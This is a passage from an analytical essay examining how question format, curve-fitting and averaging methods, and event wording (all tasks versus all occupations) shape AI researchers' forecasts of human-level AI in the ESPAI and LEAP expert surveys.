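The fixed-year date is later in every row, but not always by a factor of two. For FAOL, and for the repeat respondents in 2016, the two formats give nearly the same date for a 10% chance but seem to diverge after that. The FAOL fixed-probability group reached 50% at 70 years. The fixed-year group's medians were 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50, so matching that date would require a rise of 40 percentage points in the next 20 years. A Weibull curve through those medians doesn't reach 50% until about 140 years. Among the repeat respondents in 2016, the corresponding 50% dates are 47 years with fixed probabilities and about 92 with fixed years.

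In those two cases, the fixed-year curve is also wider as a ratio. Both are weak evidence, because one depends on a very long extrapolation from tiny probabilities and the other on groups of 27 and 22 people. The 2023 medians for HLMI come from far more researchers and are the best reason to think that the format mostly stretches the curve. But none of these cases is evidence that fixed years reduce the relative width.

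### Do the years on the form matter?

Zhang and colleagues call for research into why the effect occurs. One change between the 2016 and 2019 surveys works as an accidental experiment on this question. Both surveys covered narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, as well as human-level AI. The fixed-year form for the narrow tasks offered 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016, but 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019.

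If researchers give low probabilities whenever they are asked about a specific year, fixed years should have produced later forecasts in both surveys. If they instead anchor on the years listed in the question, the nearer years should have led to earlier forecasts.

The answers about writing a history essay fit the second idea. In 2016, the fixed-probability group's median for an even chance was 7 years, while the median fixed-year answer was 50% at 20 years, the middle date on the form. (The 2016 paper lists the middle date as 25 years, which would widen the gap.) In 2019, the fixed-probability median was 10 years, but the median fixed-year answer was again 50% at the middle date, which was now 5 years, so the fixed-year forecast had become the earlier of the two.

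The appendix of the 2019 paper gives median answers for the tasks in both surveys. For each task, a straight line between the fixed-year medians gives an approximate date at which the probability reaches 50%, which can be compared with the fixed-probability median.

| Survey | Dates offered for tasks | Fixed years later | Equal | Fixed years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10, 20 and 50 years | 15 | 3 | 2 |
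| 2019 | 1, 5 and 10 years | 6 | 0 | 14 |

The 2019 row omits two tasks whose direction is unclear. In a previous informal tally of ten tasks, fixed years produced later forecasts for five, equal forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two, so the 2016 effect looks more consistent in the longer list.

The 2019 reversal is uncertain, because 20 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6 about one time in nine. The disappearance of the strong 2016 pattern is much harder to attribute to chance. However, each group had only 10 to 29 people per task, and the tasks aren't independent because each person answered several.

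The wording also changed. The 2016 question was about when a task would be feasible, and the 2019 question was about when someone would have achieved it and made it public. The essay task went from high-school to college level. These changes can't easily explain the reversal, because both formats in 2019 used the new wording. The reversal did not extend to the 2019 survey's question about human-level AI, which still offered 10, 20 and 50 years. Fixed years still produced later forecasts for that question.

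A likely mechanism is that people tend to give each bin an equal share when they divide probability among bins. Three dates divide the future into four periods, so this tendency moves answers towards 25%, 50% and 75%. With dates of 10, 20 and 50 years, answers move towards a 50% chance within 20 years, which makes a task that people expect in 7 years seem further away. Dates of 1, 5 and 10 years move answers towards a 50% chance within 5 years, so a task that people expect in 10 years seems closer.

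However, a pull toward equal shares can't explain why fixed years give later forecasts for HLMI. The median answers for HLMI were 10%, 30% and 50%, all lower than equal shares would give, so the pull would have raised them and made HLMI look sooner than the researchers believed. Something else must more than offset the pull, either by lowering the fixed-year probabilities for distant events or by bringing the fixed-probability dates forward.

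Researchers could largely settle whether the choice of years affects the forecasts by randomly splitting the fixed-year group and asking each half about the same event at different dates, say 10, 20 and 40 years for one half and 20, 50 and 100 for the other. If the two halves' answers implied different curves, the difference in dates would be the cause.

### What else could cause it?

Someone with no ready answer may start from zero and work upwards, stopping too soon. This habit would push the two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. People given fixed probabilities would name too few years, making the event look near, while people given fixed years would name too low a probability, making it look far off.

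None of the surveys tested this idea directly. It fits the HLMI answers well, but it fits the 2019 tasks less well, since fixed years usually gave earlier dates there. Researchers' reluctance to name distant dates can't be very strong either, because when asked about FAOL, the median researcher put the 90% point 100 years away, and 15% of the group put it at 500 years or more.

Researchers seem reluctant to write "never". Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance that it comes within 30 years. On a fixed-year form, they could write 40% for 30 years. On a fixed-probability form, the correct answers are "never" for 90% and somewhat later than 30 years for 50%. A researcher in a hurry may instead answer as though HLMI were certain to arrive and write 30 years for 50%.

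The data suggest that fixed-probability questions may lead some researchers to name a date for HLMI even if they doubt it will ever arrive. AI Impacts recorded each "never" as 100 million years, and the average answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Four "nevers" among the 875 respondents would produce almost exactly that average. Either nearly every AI researcher is at least 90% sure that HLMI will eventually arrive, or the form led some doubters to name a date anyway. If some doubters did so, the fixed-probability dates are too early, especially the later ones.

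Rounding is a weaker explanation for the gap. Adamczewski notes that many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. At least 15% of the fixed-year group gave HLMI a 0% chance within 10 years, and at least half gave FAOL a 0% chance. But the gap appears in the medians, and rounding 3% down to 0% can't move a median of 30%. Even the average would fall by less than one percentage point if a quarter of the group rounded this way. Rounding up to 100% makes events look sooner. More than a quarter of the fixed-year group gave retail sales a 100% chance within 50 years, yet that group still gave later forecasts.

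Some researchers may also misread "90% likely by" as "name a date you feel confident about" and give a date only a little later than their best guess. That would make the 90% date earlier, but it wouldn't explain why the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI also differ by a factor of two.

Misreading the fixed-year question could have a larger effect. Respondents might think that each answer should cover only the period since the previous date. If they believed that HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 90% within 40, they would then write 10%, 30% and 50%. These are exactly the median fixed-year answers, and the cumulative probabilities behind them are close to what the fixed-probability group reported.

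Most respondents can't have made this mistake, because the median answers for retail sales were 50% at 20 years and 90% at 50, which add up to more than 100%. But a minority may have. In 2023, AI Impacts threw out answers from 206 of 2,752 people because their probabilities fell over time. Cumulative probabilities can't fall, but the numbers can if someone is dividing the probability among periods. AI Impacts also discarded answers that added up to 100%, but only from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who consistently divided the probability in rising amounts would therefore have stayed in the data and appeared to expect late dates. Researchers could use the published data to count the fixed-year answers that add up to exactly 100% and measure how much the gap shrinks without them.

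Based on current evidence, the fixed years given in the survey question are the best explanation for why the question format changes forecasts for individual tasks. No explanation for the effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has passed a real test.

### Comparing surveys that used different formats

The 2023 survey's headline forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Grace and colleagues explain in the preprint that they gave the two question formats equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate. Using only the fixed-probability answers would have given 2040, and using only the fixed-year answers would have given 2057.

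That 17-year gap is larger than the headline forecast's 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. If AI Impacts had switched formats between rounds, the switch could have hidden the whole change or more than doubled it. AI Impacts avoided this problem by using both formats in both rounds. It also tested the change among fixed-probability respondents only, and found that their average 50% date, excluding the most extreme answers, had moved about 12 years closer. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

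Müller and Bostrom's results and LEAP's dates for AGI come only from the fixed-probability format, so the fairest comparison is with the fixed-probability half of ESPAI, not its headline year. The definition of the event and the choice of respondents also matter. In the 2016 regression, researchers who studied as undergraduates in North America put HLMI almost three times as far away as those who did so in Asia, a much larger difference than the question format made in that survey.

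It is unclear how widely the effect applies beyond AI. According to the 2016 paper, forecasting researchers had already documented differences between the two formats, but AI Impacts had not seen this particular bias towards later dates anywhere else. The reversal for the 2019 tasks suggests that fixed years don't always produce later forecasts, even among AI researchers. Adamczewski raises the possibility that expert opinion on these questions is "undefined or unstable", in which case there may be no settled belief for either format to distort. He still prefers to combine the formats, because a summary has to be based on something.

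The choice of format can also change how expert opinion appears to shift over time. Among researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, views appeared steady in the group given fixed probabilities, while the group given fixed years appeared to become more doubtful about HLMI. For the 27 given fixed probabilities, the median date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 47 years away to 40, and a test across all their answers found no reliable change. For the 22 given fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, and the same test gave a *p*-value of 0.03. Both groups are very small.

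## How much of a published spread is doubt, disagreement or analysis?

Each ESPAI respondent gives three numbers about an event. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's numbers, then merge the curves into the one smooth curve that AI Impacts publishes for the whole panel. How they do either step can widen or narrow the published range, even if the answers stay the same.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

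The analysts need whole curves because they can't average the raw answers, which are probabilities from one group and dates from the other. They also need curves because the periods in the questions start from each round's own date, so "within 10 years" means by 2032 in one round and by 2033 in the next.

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. Its cumulative curve is

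P(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*, taken from 0 to *t*/*θ*.

Changing *θ* stretches the whole curve, and *k* sets its relative width. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analysts choose the *k* and *θ* that minimise

squared error = Σ (*p* − P(*t*))²,

where *p* is the probability that goes with date *t* in the respondent's answers.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly, but it matches a third only by chance. The median fixed-probability answers for HLMI (5, 20 and 50 years) happen to fall close to a gamma curve, which gives 4.9, 20 and 53 years when *k* is 1.5 and *θ* is 16.9.

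Suppose another researcher writes 5, 10 and 100 years, because they expect HLMI soon but see a real chance of a long delay. The curve with the smallest squared error passes through the first two points, reaches 90% in under 18 years and is practically at 100% by 100 years. Missing the third point adds little to the squared error, because a curve that stops at 100% can't overshoot a 90% answer by more than 10 percentage points, which adds at most 0.1², or 0.01. Missing a 50% answer can add up to 0.25. The answer that adds the least error when missed is therefore one of the outer two, and missing it in this way makes the researcher look surer than they are. Here, a range of 5 to 100 years shrinks to 5 to 18.

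Adamczewski found this pattern in the 2023 data. Where the gamma curve fitted badly, it matched two of the answers well and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), and the fitted curve gave just over 99.98% (about 7,000 to 1).

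Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead:

log loss = −Σ [*p* log P(*t*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − P(*t*))].

Squared error penalizes a miss from 90% to 99.98% no more than a miss from 50% to 60%, while log loss penalizes the first more than 25 times as heavily. For the researcher who wrote 5, 10 and 100 years, log loss produces a compromise curve, with probabilities of roughly 22%, 34% and 92% at those dates. This curve restores the long delay but now misses the two early answers. Adamczewski's own solution is a set of "flexible" curves that pass through all three points. Their formula is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.

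None of these changes made much difference to the average curve for the whole panel. Adamczewski also found little difference with Weibull and generalised gamma curves, and writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason is that a curve that misses a 90% answer can be at most 10 points too high at that date. Even if 15% of the panel had such a miss in the same year, this would raise the average by at most 1.5 points. Errors can be larger between the answers. For the researcher who answered 5, 10 and 100 years, the gamma curve is at about 95% at 20 years, while a straight line between the answers would be at 54%. But these errors fall in different years for different people, and they can offset each other because missed 10% answers lower the average while missed 90% answers raise it.

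The average of the individual curves can therefore be sound even when some of them badly understate an expert's doubt. This barely affects a headline date, but it matters to anyone who uses the curves to measure how uncertain each expert is.

Gamma curves also cannot represent "never", because they always climb towards 100%. Suppose a respondent answers 10 years, 30 years and "never" (recorded as 100 million years). The best gamma curve by squared error again passes through the first two points, and it reaches 90% after about 68 years. Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the number used for "never", as one would expect if the fitted curves mostly miss those answers anyway. Few people are affected in practice, since the average fixed-probability answer for a 90% chance of FAOL implies that only about 1% of that group wrote "never".

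### Averaging the curves or taking the middle one

Grace and colleagues merge the experts' curves by taking the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60% for an early year, and 40%, 90%, 99%, 100% and 100% for a late one. The mean rises from about 15% to 86%, and the median rises from 2% to 99%. Adamczewski found that the median curve also started below the mean and later overtook it for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations he plotted, so the median gave a narrower spread of dates each time.

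The gap between the mean and the median was largest for full automation of labor (FAOL). For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the curves formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. A median moves quickly from the low cluster to the high one as the high one grows past half of the respondents, while a mean moves slowly and stays between them.

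The two methods also measure different things. Suppose three experts have equally wide bell curves centred on 10, 20 and 60 years. Their cumulative curves never cross, so the median curve is the middle expert's, and its width reflects only that person's doubt. The mean curve is wider because it also includes the disagreement between the three. Grace and colleagues plot the 25% and 75% dates for each milestone and describe the intervals as "an aggregate of uncertainty expressed by participants". These intervals come from mean curves, so they would be wide even if every participant felt certain of a different date.

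Adamczewski compares the published results with his preferred version, which combines the HLMI and FAOL answers. The last column shows the time from 2023 to the 80% date divided by the time from 2023 to the 20% date.

| Event and method | 20% | 50% | 80% | Late ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 11 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 | 29 |
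| Both events, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 3.2 |

The FAOL median here, 2116, comes from the survey paper, which puts it 93 years after 2023. Adamczewski's text also has 2116, but his table has 2110. His table and text agree on the 20% and 80% dates in the bottom row.

The bottom row looks far more certain than the other two, although all three come from the same respondents. The rows differ in the event, the type of curve and the way of merging. Adamczewski found that the type of curve hardly matters. Combining the events can't explain the narrower range either. In 2047 the published HLMI curve is at 50% and the FAOL curve is above 10%, so their mean is above 30% and must have passed 20% earlier. In 2110 the two curves are at 80% and about 50%, so their mean is only about 65%. The range for a mean of both events would therefore run from before 2047 until well after 2110,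 which is wider than 2048 to 2103. Most of the apparent certainty in the bottom row comes from taking the median.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. The mean doesn't have this property, and a mean of years would be useless here because a few enormous answers would dominate it. He shades a band around the median to show the disagreement that the median leaves out. In 2048, his median curve is at 20%, while the middle half of the individual curves runs from 1% to 60%.

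Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If two experts say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric result drops to 1.0%. This method fails on the ESPAI data because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such curve can pull the result to the same extreme. When he capped the extreme values, the ordinary mean gave about the same result as ignoring everything below 10% and above 90%.

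Neither the mean nor the median is clearly the better forecast. Murphy and colleagues, who use the mean for LEAP, cite a 2010 proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. The average tends to be too wide, but people's own ranges are usually too narrow. The extra width from disagreement may therefore bring the average closer to the right width, though nobody can check this for HLMI yet.

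### Dates beyond the last question

The published FAOL curve reaches 50% after 93 years, but the fixed-year form asked about dates no more than 50 years away. Respondents given that form gave an average probability of 25% at 50 years. Beyond that point, their curves come entirely from the gamma formula.

The median fixed-year answers for FAOL were 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20 and 10% at 50. Three common types of curve can each pass through the last two points while coming within a percentage point of the first.

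| Curve | Chance at 10 years | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 140 years | 225 years |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 160 years | 285 years |
| Log-normal | 0.4% | 230 years | 620 years |

The respondent's answers give no reason to prefer one row to another. Adamczewski found that the type of curve hardly matters, but this is less reassuring here because the Weibull and gamma curves he compared have fairly similar tails. The extreme case is the 80% date of 2843 in the published FAOL results, which is 820 years after the survey and 770 years after the last date on the fixed-year form.

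The HLMI median is much more reliable because it is 24 years away, between the 20 and 40 years that the fixed-year form asked about. But the 80% date for HLMI is 87 years away, more than twice as far as the last date on the form.

Analysts also extrapolate to dates earlier than those on the fixed-year form. The 10% date for HLMI was 2027, only four years after the survey, but the earliest date on that form was 10 years after it. Murphy and colleagues point out that such estimates depend on an assumed type of curve and generally leave no room for sudden jumps. If a researcher thought that nothing would happen for eight years and that a breakthrough might then come quickly, the fitted curve would still rise smoothly from the start.

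### Splitting the spread

The identity that LEAP uses to separate doubt from disagreement is the law of total variance:

pooled variance = average of the experts' own variances (doubt) + variance of the experts' means (disagreement).

If the three experts centred on 10, 20 and 60 years each have a standard deviation of 10 years, each expert's own variance is 10², or 100. The mean of the three centres is 30, and the centres are 20, 10 and 30 years away from it, so the variance of the centres is (400 + 100 + 900)/3, or about 467. The total variance is about 100 + 467 = 567, and doubt makes up 100/567 of it, or about 18%.

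| Change | Average own variance | Variance of means | Share from doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 467 | 18% |
| Each standard deviation doubles | 400 | 467 | 46% |
| Every centre and standard deviation doubles | 400 | 1,867 | 18% |
| The latest expert moves from 60 to 30 years | 100 | 67 | 60% |

A question format that doubled every expert's stated uncertainty would raise doubt's share of the spread from 18% to 46%. A format that doubled every date would make the pooled range twice as wide in years but leave the share at 18%. In the last row, no expert becomes less certain, but doubt makes up most of the spread because the experts now nearly agree. A reader can't tell from the share alone whether a format has made experts more doubtful, and needs the two variances separately.

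The raw fixed-probability answers in ESPAI allow a rough version of this split, which works better in logarithms because a few very late dates then don't dominate. Among the experts who gave dates for set probabilities, the middle 70% put the 50% date for HLMI between 7 and 50 years away. If the dates are log-normal, this gives a standard deviation of 0.95 for disagreement. The median answers for 10% and 90% were 5 and 50 years, which gives 0.90 for one expert's doubt. The answers at the early end of the panel (2 and 15 years) and the late end (20 and 100 years) imply less doubt, at 0.79 and 0.63. Squaring these figures to get variances puts doubt's share of the total within this group between 30% and 47%.

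AI Impacts then averages this group with the fixed-year group, whose central date is twice as far away. The gap between the formats adds a third source of spread, with a variance of (ln 2 / 2)², or 0.12. If the two groups are otherwise alike, doubt makes up 28% to 44% of the combined variance, disagreement 49% to 64%, and the gap between the formats only 7% to 9%. The format therefore changes the central HLMI date a lot but adds little to the width of the pooled curve, because the researchers already disagree by much more than a factor of two.

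The same calculation gives a different result for FAOL, where doubt makes up just 9% to 24% of the fixed-probability group's variance. The middle 70% of that group put the 50% date between 20 and 200 years away, while the median answers for 10% and 90% were only 40 and 100 years. The small share for doubt fits the two clusters that Adamczewski found. These figures are only a guide, because they treat the answers at different probability levels as if they came from one person. The published data would allow a proper calculation.

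### How LEAP gets its split

For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They use a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, such as a percentage, and a gamma distribution if it has only one. They choose the curve whose percentiles come closest to the expert's answers, again by least squares, but they measure each error in the units of the answer, while AI Impacts measures it in probability. If the fitted 75th percentile is 40 years too early, it counts as an error of 40 years. This method is therefore less likely to fit a distant answer badly, though it tends to give the most weight to the largest numbers.

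The researchers give some experts more weight than others when averaging the fitted curves, so that the panel better resembles the population it came from. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, doubt accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

That average covers questions with different splits. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, the pooled standard deviation grows from 5.7 percentage points in 2025 to 22 in 2030, while doubt's share falls from 65% to 53%. The share falls because disagreement grows faster than doubt, not because the experts are surer about 2030. These figures imply that the typical expert's own standard deviation rises from about 4.6 points to 16, and disagreement from about 3.4 points to 15.

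The split also depends on parts of the distribution that LEAP's questions don't cover. Half of each expert's probability lies outside the lower and upper quartiles, and variance is very sensitive to distant values. Suppose an expert gives a lower quartile of 10 years, a median of 18 and an upper quartile of 30. A gamma curve fits these answers almost perfectly and has a standard deviation of about 16.5 years. A log-normal curve through the same lower and upper quartiles fits nearly as well, with a median of 17.3, but its standard deviation is 23.4 years, which makes its variance twice as large. If a panel of such experts had an even split between doubt and disagreement under gamma curves, switching to log-normal curves would raise doubt's share to about two-thirds, as long as disagreement stayed the same. Disagreement would actually change a little, because the experts' means also depend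 on the tails.

Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails, so they report simpler measures alongside the split. The problem is smaller for percentages, which can't go above 100%, than for dates or sums of money. Also asking each expert for a 95th percentile would give the analyst some reason to choose between the gamma curve, which puts it at about 54 years, and the log-normal curve, which puts it at about 66.

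Even with the right tails, the split would measure only the doubt that experts state. In the presidents experiment by Haran and colleagues, ranges computed from bins were twice as wide as the ranges people gave directly. If a change of format doubled the standard deviation of every LEAP expert and left their means alone, doubt's share would rise from 49% to about 79%. Nobody has tested a change of format on the panel, and LEAP's percentiles may already produce wider ranges than a direct request for a range would. Still, the nearly even split comes from one answer format, and another format could produce a different split from the same beliefs.

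### AGI dates and growth forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute reports AGI dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 from LEAP's spring 2026 round. Each date is the experts' median answer for one of the three percentiles, which is effectively Adamczewski's way of merging curves. The range of 2039 to 2065 therefore shows roughly how unsure a typical expert is, and leaves out most of the disagreement between experts.

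The published ESPAI curve is a mean, so it is not a fair comparison for this range. Its HLMI dates run from 8 years away at 20% probability to 87 years away at 80%. The median fixed-probability answers from 2023 allow a fairer comparison. The gamma curve for those answers has quartiles of about 10 and 35 years, a ratio of 3.4, compared with 3 for the LEAP dates. The events, panels and years all differ, but a typical expert's relative doubt looks much the same in both surveys.

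The LEAP dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they leave out the 20% chance that the median expert gives to AGI arriving later or never. For an expert with exactly the median answers, the overall chance of AGI reaches 25% in about 2042, when the conditional chance is 31%. It reaches 75% when the conditional chance is 94%, probably in the 2080s. The interquartile range is then about 40 years or more, compared with 26 in the published figures.

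Superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts, gave a median AGI date of 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median. That gap is small compared with the typical expert's 26-year range. The same round also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. For this question, the post gives only the medians, which were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Readers can't tell from these how sure anyone was, only that the groups disagreed.

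LEAP sometimes collects forecasts further into the tails. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which panelists forecast when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032. The median superforecaster and the median member of the public gave the same 5% date, but their 50% dates were 2033 and 2031 respectively. An analyst who had only the 50% dates would probably have shifted each group's whole curve and missed that the groups agreed about the early tail.

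Overall forecasts of economic growth can hide disagreement that appears when forecasters are asked to assume a particular pace of AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and other groups for an overall forecast of the US economy, then for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%, and the economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together. When they assumed rapid progress, the economists' forecast rose to 3.5% and the range of plausible outcomes widened.

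Both results can come from the same beliefs. Suppose two economists each see a 15% chance of rapid progress and agree about everything else, but one expects growth of 3% in that case and the other expects 7%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.6 percentage points, which is 15% of the four-point gap. A survey that asked only for the overall forecast would make them seem to nearly agree.

Karger and colleagues also use a variance decomposition, but they apply it to the disagreement between experts. Experts can disagree about long-run growth because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, or because they expect the same advances to have different economic effects. The second source accounts for more of the disagreement. Much of the disagreement about growth would therefore remain even with better forecasts of AI capabilities.

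## How much does the wording of the event matter?

In ESPAI, describing the event differently while keeping the answer format the same has moved the dates more than changing the format. In every round, some researchers estimated when machines will be able to do all human tasks, and others estimated when machines will be able to do all human occupations. The central date for occupations has always been more than 60 years later.

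### All tasks or all occupations

The HLMI question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question about full automation of labor (FAOL) asks the same about every occupation. In 2023, both questions told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues report the dates for a 50% chance of each event.

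| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Years until FAOL ÷ years until HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |

In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations (full automation of labor, or FAOL) instead of tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) put the forecast date almost four times as far away. Asking for probabilities at fixed years instead of years at fixed probabilities only doubled the forecast time to HLMI. The FAOL date of 2116 is later than 2110, when the published HLMI curve reaches 80%.

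The gap is odd because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, HLMI sets the higher bar, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. Differences between the people in the two groups probably don't explain the gap either. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, respondents receive their questions at random, and even the smaller group, for FAOL, had 774 people in 2023.

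Asking different specialists nearly the same question made much less difference. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked AI experts and roboticists about HLMI in almost the same words as the 2016 survey. The median was 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists, and Grace and colleagues give 2057 as the comparable figure for their own respondents.

ESPAI also has a third, indirect way of estimating when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers estimate how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area has happened since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years in 2023, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But this projection covers one area at a time and assumes that progress doesn't speed up.

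### The gap in the raw answers

The median answers that Adamczewski lists for 2023 show the gap in both formats.

| What the form supplied | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | 40 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years | 100 years |
| 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Both formats give a date for both questions only at a 10% chance. At that probability, asking about FAOL instead of HLMI makes the time until the forecast date eight times as long with fixed probabilities and five times as long with fixed years. Switching from fixed probabilities to fixed years has less effect, doubling the time for HLMI and adding a quarter for FAOL.

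The wording also changes how wide the typical forecast is. With fixed probabilities, the 10% and 90% dates are 45 years apart for HLMI and 60 years apart for FAOL, so FAOL looks more uncertain in years. As a ratio, the FAOL forecast is much narrower, because its 90% date is 2.5 times as far away as its 10% date, compared with 10 times for HLMI. Changing the question format seemed to stretch the HLMI curve without changing this ratio much. The FAOL dates are later than the HLMI dates by 35, 50 and 50 years at the three probabilities, which looks more like an added delay of several decades than a stretch.

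The difference in relative width disappears among the later answers. The 85th-percentile answers for a 10% and a 90% chance are 20 and 100 years for HLMI and 100 and 500 years for FAOL, a ratio of 5 in both cases. Experts disagree somewhat more about FAOL. Within the middle 70% of answers for the 50% date, the longest is 10 times the shortest for FAOL and about 7 times for HLMI. The occupation wording therefore produced later dates and more disagreement, but less relative uncertainty in the typical answer. That last change isn't visible in the published FAOL curve, which averages everyone's forecasts and so looks much wider than the HLMI curve.

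### Why are occupations so much later?

Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People answering about FAOL could allow for wars and other disasters, which would make their dates later.

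Allowing for disasters can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. On the fixed-year form, the average chance within 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If disasters accounted for the whole difference, the FAOL group must have seen about a 67% chance that one would block an arrival otherwise due within the decade. The 20-year averages, 34.7% and 12.3%, imply a 65% chance, but the risk should be higher over two decades than over one.

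The other difference is the questions that came before FAOL. Respondents first gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and gave dates for it. Suppose a researcher names nursing and sees a 10% chance that it will be automatable within 40 years. FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, including nursing, so its 10% date can't be earlier than 40 years. A researcher who answers the HLMI question hasn't set a minimum like this and may never think of nursing. The raw answers only partly support this explanation. A minimum should mainly push back the early dates, and the gap is largest there in relative terms. The FAOL date is eight times as far away as the HLMI date at 10%, but only twice as far at 90%. In years, though, the gap is smaller at 10%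 (35 years) than at 90% (50 years).

If the earlier questions do cause the gap, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered. If five hard tasks each have an independent 80% chance of becoming feasible within 40 years, the chance that all five will be feasible is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A researcher who pictures only one of them might answer 80%. But a list of hard jobs could also make people too pessimistic, and the survey doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

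Respondents asked about FAOL seem to give late dates even without thinking of an obscure occupation that would be automated last. In 2016, the group asked about occupations expected the automation of AI research alone to take 80 years among those who had been undergraduates in Europe, 109 among those in Asia and 124 among those in North America. The group asked about tasks expected machines to do every task, presumably including AI research, in 45 years. The Asian figure for AI research was even later than the 104 years for all occupations in the same region, though a difference that small could be noise.

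The name "full automation of labor" (FAOL) may also make people think about unemployment and how quickly employers would adopt AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, despite the survey's instruction to ignore adoption. Busy respondents could have read the question the same way.

Or respondents may see an occupation as more than its tasks. A surgeon has to decide what to do next and cope when an operation goes wrong. Someone who thinks of "tasks" as short, well-defined pieces of work might expect machines to do all of a surgeon's tasks decades before they can do the whole job. In that case, the two questions are about different events, and the gap between the answers reflects a real belief.

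AI Impacts could separate most of these explanations by changing one part of the survey at a time for random subsets of the FAOL group. Some would be told to assume that science continues undisrupted, some would answer about FAOL before the individual occupations, and some would see a neutral name for the event. With as many respondents as in 2023, a test of the order alone would have about 190 people in each group who answered with dates. Given how much the FAOL dates varied, that should be enough to detect an order effect that explains a quarter of the gap. AI Impacts could also ask part of the HLMI group to name and date the hardest task first. If their HLMI dates then moved most of the way towards the FAOL dates, thinking about hard cases would be the likely cause of the gap.

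The published 2023 data allow a weaker test. If the earlier answers set a minimum, many FAOL dates should match the date the same person gave for a late occupation. But people who believed that occupation would be automated last would also give matching dates, so a match wouldn't prove that the order of the questions mattered.

Until someone runs such a test, readers need both dates. Adamczewski, who combines the two questions in one curve, found that others have reported the HLMI results far more widely than the FAOL results, so most readers have seen only the earlier date.

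### A share of votes or a probability

The wording of one LEAP question led to confusion about what its answers meant. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for the general level of progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, originally reported these forecasts as probabilities, with the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

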